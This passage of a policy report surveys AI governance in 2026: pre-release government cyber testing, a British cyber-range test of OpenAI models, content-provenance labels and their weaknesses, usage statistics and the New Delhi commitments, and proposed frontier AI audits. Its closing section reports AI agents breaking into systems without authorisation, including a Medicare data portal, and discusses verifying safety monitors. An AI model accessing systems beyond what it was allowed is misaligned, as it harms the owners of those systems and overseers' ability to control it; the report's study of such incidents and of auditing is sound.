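The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, so the new process cannot replace CAISI's broader tests. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, which rules out a release gate of the kind Belfield described.

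The White House met its 1 August deadline but refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

The White House acknowledged discussing the unpublished AI review framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that large companies had read it, while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on a lawsuit over the secrecy.

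There is a case for keeping parts of this testing secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the main purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Secret test questions are also harder for a company to train its model on. But neither is a reason to hide how the government chooses the trusted partners who gain early access to valuable models.

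The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes publishing those criteria. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, which would allow independent review without making the tests public.

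### A British test in late 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports how three OpenAI models performed in Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer network. AISI and a security firm had designed the network to be hard to attack and had not planted any way in. Each model had to take control of the research department's Windows systems without instructions on how to do it.

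| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two Astra models did original security research during the test and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier simulated networks.

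The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, though the models still had no passwords.

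These conditions make it hard to estimate the danger to a real company, but they do not explain why the two Astra models succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The increase in ability between the models therefore seems real. AISI plans to fix the router problem and test future models from both outside and inside the network.

OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI released the model anyway, with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests and extra checks on customers who wanted wider access. AISI published its findings about two weeks later. The same day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their defences urgently and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were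 probably out of date.

The British government used the results mainly to prepare defenders, which does not require the power to block a model. But defenders would have benefited from getting the warning before the launch. An agreement could let testers publish a general warning early and withhold details that would help attackers.

### When a company declines

Neither Britain nor the United States has a general law that penalises a company for refusing to let an institute test its model before release. Meta suffered no obvious consequence when it withheld access from AISI in 2024. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a company that refuses to let it evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission does not need a voluntary agreement to carry out an evaluation, but it does not routinely check every model before release.

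American companies may still hesitate to refuse. *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the June order creates no mandatory barrier to release but offers incentives to participate. The government is also a large customer and helps decide who gets early access to models. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use the trusted-partner process against companies in conflict with the administration.

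However, cooperation does not guarantee good treatment. Anthropic had an agreement with the American institute throughout its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but the government still took the company's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026.

Developers that publish their weights cannot prevent governments from testing their models. AISI has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it could download without the developer's cooperation. But testers who wait for the public release get the model at the same time as criminals, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies if the testers find something dangerous.

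Among the leading Western developers, government testing before release now seems to be expected. Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft announced its own on the day it joined CAISI's programme. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google evidently thought it would be judged by whether it had given AISI access, as one would expect if a norm existed.

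The norm is narrow in that companies are expected to let a government examine a model, but not to wait for its approval or to accept publication by a fixed date. The norm may also face competition from private testing. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord promising to use independent external auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control, none of which involves government testers.

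## Labels that show how content was made, and the standards bodies

Labels can tell someone who sees a convincing video whether an AI made it, which government testing of a model before its release can't do. In 2023 companies promised the White House they would develop labels for AI-generated audio and images. A coalition that Adobe, Microsoft and four other organisations founded in 2021 had already published a specification for such labels. China, India and the EU have since made labels compulsory. None of their laws names the coalition's specification, although the European rules come close to requiring it.

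### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed a record, called a manifest, that describes the history of an image, video or audio file. It can state which camera took a photo, that an editor cropped it, or that an AI model generated it. Going by the description in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the process has roughly four steps:

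1. The camera or program that makes the file computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the file.
2. It puts the hash and its statements about the file into the manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key.
3. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who holds that key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a site really belongs to a bank.
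4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the authority on a list of trusted ones. C2PA (2025) dates its own list to January 2024.

If the checks succeed, the viewer knows who signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* points out that the checks cannot show whether the signer told the truth or what happened before the first signature. Someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen with a signing camera, and the file would carry a genuine record of a new photograph.

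The checks also have weaknesses, as Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Adam Horshack had shown how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's viewer still accepted the signature, while another approved viewer rejected it. Neither viewer showed that the certificate had been revoked, and the specification does not require viewers to check. The researchers also altered the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved viewer displayed the false location without a warning. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until the coalition fixes such problems.

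The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* presents the coalition's certification programme as a way to ensure that products are secure and work together. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification depends largely on companies' own reports of compliance.

A person can hide an image's origin without attacking the signature. The manifest is stored in the image file, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and most upload systems discard it. A viewer can infer little from a missing manifest, because most genuine photos don't have one either.

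### Invisible watermarks

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the content itself. In an image, it consists of pixel changes that are too small for people to notice but that a detector can recognise. In text, it is a statistical pattern that the model creates by slightly favouring some words over others.

Watermarks often survive a screenshot or compression, which destroy a C2PA manifest, but they convey less information. A detector typically estimates whether a particular company's tools made the content and doesn't give the history of edits. The public usually has to use the company's own detector, whereas anyone can write software that reads a manifest.

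### One image on three platforms

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) followed AI-generated files from creation to display. On 21 September 2026 they asked ChatGPT for a hyperrealistic image of a person walking down the street. The file contained a C2PA manifest, other metadata identifying it as AI-generated, and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's detector also recognised it.

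The researchers posted the image on Instagram, TikTok and X with the standard settings and waited 24 hours. By then, Instagram and X had labelled it as AI-generated, but TikTok had not. TikTok says its detection methods include reading C2PA metadata, and it had joined the coalition's steering committee two months before the test.

They then downloaded their test files again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the metadata and manifests were gone, but OpenAI's and Google's detectors still worked. Someone who saved the image from X and posted it elsewhere would therefore probably be sharing a file with a watermark and no manifest. The next platform could label it automatically only if it checked for that watermark or had some other way to recognise AI images.

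### From an industry coalition to a draft ISO standard

C2PA combined two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, in which the BBC and Microsoft took part. Its members first had to persuade other companies to use the specification. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that supported it.

Fears about elections then widened support for the idea. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The companies promised to work towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated content, and the accord named C2PA and SynthID as examples of suitable technology. The accord set no deadline or penalties. Google joined C2PA's steering committee the same month, and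 OpenAI followed in May. By February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications.

The coalition has also taken its specification to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where it is draft standard 22144. There is unusually good evidence that the draft came from the companies. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a "model for storing and accessing cryptographically verifiable information". *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, from the professional society for information science ASIS&T, describes the ISO draft in the same words and identifies its subject as the C2PA architecture.

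The German standards body DIN says on its page *Authenticity of information* that the project started in October 2024, and lists a draft from January 2025. ISO had apparently not published the standard by the spring of 2026, when Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that C2PA was not an international standard. A related standard, JPEG Trust, was published in 2025, according to the Estonian standards body EVS. International standards have also shaped C2PA, which packages its manifests in a format that ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), had already standardised.

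### Who writes standards, and how they gain legal force

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and the IEC works in much the same way. Companies have no vote, but their employees can join the committees that draft standards if a national body nominates them. Employers usually pay for these employees' time and travel, so a large company can afford to send several engineers for years, while a university or charity struggles to send one.

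A draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). Draft 22144 is on a fast track, so ASIS&T expected it to go straight to publication after a positive vote. ASIS&T thought the technical details were fine but voted against the draft over a minor issue, asking the editors in its comments to check which versions of other standards the draft cited.

Europe has three official standards bodies. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, and the votes of larger countries count for more. Companies can join the third, ETSI, directly. The EU helps fund groups that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, partly to balance the companies that pay for their own participation.

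A voluntary standard gains legal force when a law benefits those who follow it. The European Commission can ask European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. This arrangement can also delay the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes part of the burden of complying with the AI Act to late standards, and it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

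From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853 will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. A platform could argue that an industry coalition is not such a body, but that argument would be much weaker if ISO published the coalition's specification.

Some standards govern how a company is run, not what it produces. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, audit itself and keep improving. Independent firms can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. But 42001 doesn't specify how to label an image, so a certified company could still produce images that no other company's software recognises as AI-generated. A technical standard such as the C2PA draft is meant to prevent this.

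### The European, Chinese and Indian rules

| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from older systems | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Makers of AI tools | Machine-readable marks on all output | Hidden labels, plus visible ones where content could mislead | Prominent labels and permanent metadata |
| Platforms | No direct duty under the AI Act | Must check for hidden labels and warn users | Large ones must ask uploaders, verify their answers and display labels |
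| Technique | The Act names none; a voluntary code names two | Metadata in a prescribed format | Metadata or another suitable method |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI-generated output to be detectable as such, by means that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Businesses that publish deepfakes must also label them visibly, but people acting in a purely personal capacity don't have to.

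The techniques come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is separate from the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Six independent experts led the drafting. Signatories must normally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text cannot hold metadata, so a watermark is enough. A company may later use a different technique if it can prove that the new one works at least as well.

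IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, argues that only C2PA meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code never mentions C2PA. IPTC is not a neutral judge, because the chair of its provenance committee co-founded Project Origin. Still, the code calls for signed, time-stamped and tamper-evident records, which is essentially what C2PA offers.

The code adopts only part of the coalition's idea. C2PA wanted to record the whole history of files, including genuine photographs. Signatories to the code have to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the content. According to the National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, the first draft made fuller information about a file's origin compulsory, but the final version made it optional.

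By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 had signed the section for companies that make AI systems. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those 103, but not xAI, TikTok or Adobe. As with the code for general-purpose models, companies that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that AI systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The maximum fine for failing to do so is the same as for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

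China's rules are much more specific. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, prescribes the name and contents of the metadata field, including a code for the company that made the content. It also requires visible text on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side. Platforms that find the hidden label must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If they find only indirect signs, they must tell users that they suspect the content is AI-generated. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. They also don't require the metadata to be signed, so it is easier to forge than a C2PA manifest.

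India's October 2025 draft rules would also have prescribed the size of labels, requiring them to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio recording. The final rules instead require a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata or another technical way to identify the tool that made the content. They also forbid platforms from letting users remove the labels.

The expectation that AI content should be labeled has therefore spread further than the coalition's method of labeling it. An image with a C2PA manifest may satisfy the European code's metadata requirement, but its maker would still have to add a separate field to meet China's requirements.

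### Whether platforms keep and show the labels

The ChatGPT image was one of 17 files, from ten AI tools, that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Seven of the 59 came from Luma, whose files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. Without them, the rate was 34 of 52, or 65%. The table compares these results with those of an earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator, as reported by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

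| Platform | Indicator's test | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The comparison is rough because Indicator used only content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models, and both tests were small, but the change on Instagram is probably too large to be sampling error. X labelled everything from Grok, the model made by its sister company xAI, but nothing from Adobe, even though Adobe's files had valid C2PA manifests.

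Labels were less common on posts that people had made themselves. In August 2026 the researchers collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them closely. Of the 500, 400 came from searches for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and 43 of those 400 were deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, counting only those with view data.

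That figure comes from a few dozen posts, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. It also doesn't measure the effect of Article 50, because the duty was only weeks old, older AI systems were still exempt, and some posts dated from previous years. But it suggests that labels work less well in practice than in the upload test, since the researchers left the marks on their files intact and other people may not.

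Platforms also have a commercial reason to hold back on labelling, because several studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that people engage less with content labelled as AI-generated. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. It suggests labels as one way to do this but doesn't strictly require them.

### Privacy, cost and removal

A detailed record of where a photo came from could expose a journalist's source or a protester. C2PA therefore lets companies leave some data outside the signed part of a file so that people can delete it later. Because this data is unsigned, the researchers could change the Pixel photo's location unnoticed. Golaszewski and colleagues propose extra signatures that would allow deletions without permitting forgery. Watermarks can avoid the problem by carrying less information. Anthropic announced in August 2026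 that future Claude models would watermark their text with a mark that cannot be traced to a person, organisation or conversation (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

Anthropic's announcement drew a different complaint, that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The code requires watermarks on text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 words.

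Small developers may find two layers of marking expensive. The code promises them simpler ways to comply and lets them rely on marks supplied by a model's original developer or a specialist firm. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, and about half were small and new companies. This is weak evidence that marking is affordable, because most signatories joined only the section on visible labels, which doesn't require building a watermark.

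The ease of removing labels is a harder problem to solve. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter people from stripping metadata only by treating its absence as suspicious, which would be unfair until most genuine content had it too. The code addresses this with a second layer, watermarks, which survived ordinary uploads in September. But the researchers weren't trying to destroy them, and someone who runs a downloadable model on a private computer can often switch the watermark off. Some studies have also found that people who see labels on some AI content become more inclined to believe unlabeled fakes, so labels can help someone who avoids them.

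Watermarks are also inconvenient to check. A fact-checker who finds an image without metadata has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to provide either a common way to direct such queries to the right detector or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

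## Company usage statistics and the New Delhi commitments

Safety tests, system cards and labels describe AI models or their output. Since late 2024, some companies have also published statistics on what people use the models for. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 13 developers promised to publish such statistics and to test their models in more languages. Several of them were already publishing usage figures, but it is not clear that their reports inspired the promise.

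### How companies turn conversations into statistics

A company can see how people use its chatbot, but it has reasons not to publish this information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, points out that users type in private and commercial secrets, that reading their conversations can distress reviewers, and that published figures might help competitors. Anthropic built a system, also called Clio, that uses Claude to read the conversations.

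Claude first writes a short description of each conversation in a sample, noting details such as what the user asked for but leaving out names and other private information. Software then groups descriptions with similar meanings, and Claude gives each group a title and summary. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. Finally, Claude checks the remaining summaries and removes any that could still identify a person or a small organisation.

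A hypothetical company samples 10,000 conversations and keeps only groups with at least 50 conversations from at least 20 accounts. One group, on preparing for exams, has 1,200 conversations from 900 accounts, so the company reports that exams make up 12% of use. Another has 60 conversations about staff shifts at a particular hospital, but they come from only three accounts, so the company drops it. Without the minimum number of accounts, colleagues might have recognised the three people.

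Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, describes a way to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

Anthropic then used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched a million conversations to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters in only about 4%. A task counted only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five accounts.

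OpenAI's team described its study as building on Anthropic's. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a model sort messages into categories they had chosen in advance. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of public chat logs, gives an example of instructions for such a model, with "rewrite this HR complaint" classed as work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as not work. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, OpenAI found that users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to do a task in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

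Microsoft measured something different. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), from that November, introduced indices that compare where people develop, host and use AI.

### The two commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names 11 of the signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

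*What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) describes the first commitment as a promise by companies to "publish statistical insights" from anonymised and aggregated usage data. This is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and the economy. Companies can publish the figures themselves or through international collaborations, and The Asia Group reports that they should do so by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods. A company could therefore probably keep the promise with a short report on whatever it preferred to measure.

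The second commitment is to improve how companies test models in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that existing tests neglect. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) credit this commitment to years of work by language researchers and campaigners. They cite a review by Microsoft researchers that found some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests.

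Translating an English test does not solve this problem. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a translated American health test might include no questions about it. A model could pass the test in Hindi and still answer badly when an Indian patient describes the symptoms. Bhatia and her co-authors want local experts to help write the tests and independent evaluators to run some of them. They warn that the commitment could otherwise become a box-checking exercise.

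### Where the first promise came from

The company reports meet the timing test because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had all published usage research by November 2025, three months before the summit.

The wording is less helpful. In a summit speech, broadcast by CNBC-TV18 as *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's Economic Index publishes "statistical insights" into how AI affects jobs. Kumar's account of the promise uses the same phrase. But Amodei also said in the speech that Anthropic was joining the commitments, so he presumably knew their contents and may have taken the phrase from them. Terms such as "anonymised" and "aggregated" are too common in data protection to point to any one company.

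There is also no clear citation. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw presented the commitments as a "shared vision", which does not show who proposed what. The Indian government also had its own reason to ask for the data, since it wanted to know which skills workers would need.

The evidence therefore shows that company reports came before the promise, but not that they inspired it. Some influence is plausible, because Amodei offered the Index in his speech as Anthropic's contribution. At the least, the reports showed officials that companies could publish such figures, and companies already doing so could sign with little extra work. OpenAI launched OpenAI Signals, a regular series of usage statistics, on 20 February, according to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026). That was the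 day after the announcement, so OpenAI must have prepared the series beforehand.

### What India wanted

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on who would benefit from the technology. Vaishnaw wanted a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance" that balanced innovation with fairness. The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"* reports that the government also promoted a shared collection of AI applications for education, health and farming. The government wanted investment too, and Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years.

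These aims explain much of the difference from Seoul, where companies had promised to set limits on severe risks and to hold back a model that exceeded them. Neither New Delhi commitment restricts what a company can release. They deal with whether AI will take people's jobs and whether it works in their languages, problems that matter more to a country whose people mostly use foreign models.

India also had some bargaining power because it was the second-largest market for both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru on 16 February, the day the summit began, and announced partnerships with Indian organisations. It described India as home to some of the most technically intense AI work anywhere (Anthropic, 2026). A company seeking customers in India had a commercial reason to sign the commitments, and better performance in Indian languages would help it sell its products.

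American policy probably limited what else India could have achieved. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI in his speech and urged countries to build on American technology. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, but they might not both have endorsed a stricter one.

### What signatories have published since

OpenAI (2026) promised to update Signals quarterly with data that anyone can download. The data exclude users under 18 and people who have opted out of having their data used for training. Signals also uses differential privacy, which adds small random errors to the figures so that nobody can identify individuals from them.

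OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, published on 30 June 2026, found that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start.

In May, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population had used AI in the first quarter, up from 16.3%. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States.

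Both companies were continuing work they had begun before the summit, so these reports are weak evidence that the commitment changed what they did. A better test will be whether companies with no earlier series of reports, perhaps including some of the Indian developers, publish one by the Geneva summit.

There is less to report on languages. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions investment in models' abilities in poorly represented languages, which is different from publishing how well the models perform in them. Anthropic was working with the Indian organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project to test Claude in Indian languages on farming, law and education. Amodei described this work at the summit, so it too had begun before Anthropic signed.

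The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's framework for the Hiroshima code. But the OECD does not verify those reports, and Meta has not yet filed one.

### Why the figures are hard to compare or check

Two signatories have published figures on how Indians use their chatbots, and the figures look contradictory. The table compares them with those from an independent study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which has the same main title as OpenAI's paper. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations.

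| | OpenAI, India | Anthropic, India | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT | Claude | ChatGPT |
| What they counted | Messages | Conversations | Conversations |
| Work | About 35% | 51.3% | About as common as coursework |
| Coursework | No separate figure | 20.9% | About as common as work |
| Personal use | No separate figure | 27.8% | 55–64% in each country |

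OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that Indians use AI mostly outside work, while Anthropic's brief on India suggests the opposite. Both can be right, because Claude attracts many programmers and the companies count different things. For example, if someone has a 39-message conversation about a film and sends a single work request in another conversation, work makes up half of the conversations but only 2.5% of the messages.

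Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Anthropic's three categories but found about two or more times as much personal use as Anthropic had, so the choice of categories cannot explain the whole difference. Their sample may explain some of it, since the participants did paid online tasks, many were students, and relatively few had office jobs.

The categories still determine what a government can learn from usage statistics. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that health was a distinctive use of ChatGPT in India, but OpenAI's standard categories do not list it separately. A question about symptoms and one about religious practice can both count as "practical guidance", so an Indian health official would learn little from that total.

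Both companies also left business customers out of these figures. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates use at work. The omission is serious for a promise about jobs, because a firm that replaces its call centre with AI would normally do so through a business account. Even complete usage data would not show whether anyone had lost a job.

Outsiders cannot check the figures properly because companies release totals but keep the conversations private. For example, Anthropic estimates in its brief that Claude lets Indian users finish tasks 15 times faster, in about 15 minutes instead of 3.8 hours. To test that, a researcher would need to see the tasks and judge how long they would have taken without AI. Publishing the conversations would violate users' privacy. Chat histories donated by users partly solve this problem, and companies could also let independent researchers rerun the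 analysis on the companies' systems.

### Whether the summit abandoned safety

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thought the summit had left out the most important issues. He told Nolan that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but the official outcome did not include these risks. Some policymakers thought the event was more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

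Others considered the wider agenda an improvement. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a gradual shift in focus from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact. Bhatia and colleagues called the language commitment "a massive step forward". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about loss of control, was pleased that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

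India did have some interest in safety. Testing in more languages is partly a safety measure, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Telugu, as the Singapore-led exercise suggested. The summit also produced a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and tests for secure and reliable AI.

Brakel's complaint is nevertheless justified for the most severe risks. The Seoul commitments remained in place, but neither New Delhi commitment put pressure on the companies that had not yet met the Seoul ones. As the Indian government described it, the promise on usage statistics concerns jobs, skills and productivity, but it could also have covered safety. Anthropic had used Clio to find and ban a network of accounts that was producing spam, and companies could publish totals for attempted misuse in much the same way as totals for homework or coding.

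## Outside audits and incident reports in the accords of 2026

Outsiders can check little of what AI developers publish in usage statistics, system cards or reports to the OECD. In the autumn of 2026, leading developers promised more outside scrutiny in two texts, neither of them legally binding. In a White House accord on 29 September, six companies agreed to have outsiders assess their safety controls. In the Paris Call of 9 November, a different group of companies joined nine governments in promising comparable evaluations and better warnings about incidents.

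### What an auditor would examine

Unlike a model test, which measures what a model can do, an audit examines the company that built it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information", such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

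Suppose a company claims to monitor every AI agent its engineers use. A tester who receives the model can find out whether it is good at hacking, but not whether the monitor is running. An auditor might test the model, but could also read the logs, ask who can switch the monitor off, interview the people who receive its alerts, and check whether the board heard about any failures.

The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also apply to models that a company uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test environment, so a check just before a product's release would have come too late.

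Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI; matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
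| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Even AAL-1 would be an improvement for many companies. Most outside assessments rely on public information, and developers that grant more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

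Audit findings would also need to expire. Companies change their models and software constantly, so a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, automated checks of things that change quickly, and a new review after any serious incident.

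Independence is harder to secure, because the company normally pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would enforce standards, as an American oversight board does for the accounting firms that audit public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably gain work or influence if audits became common. That is a reason to examine their proposals carefully, although the same people know the most about what current assessments miss.

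### The agents that broke into other systems

Incidents did more than proposals to put outside scrutiny on governments' agendas. A month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases involving its own models and that Meta also reported unauthorised access.

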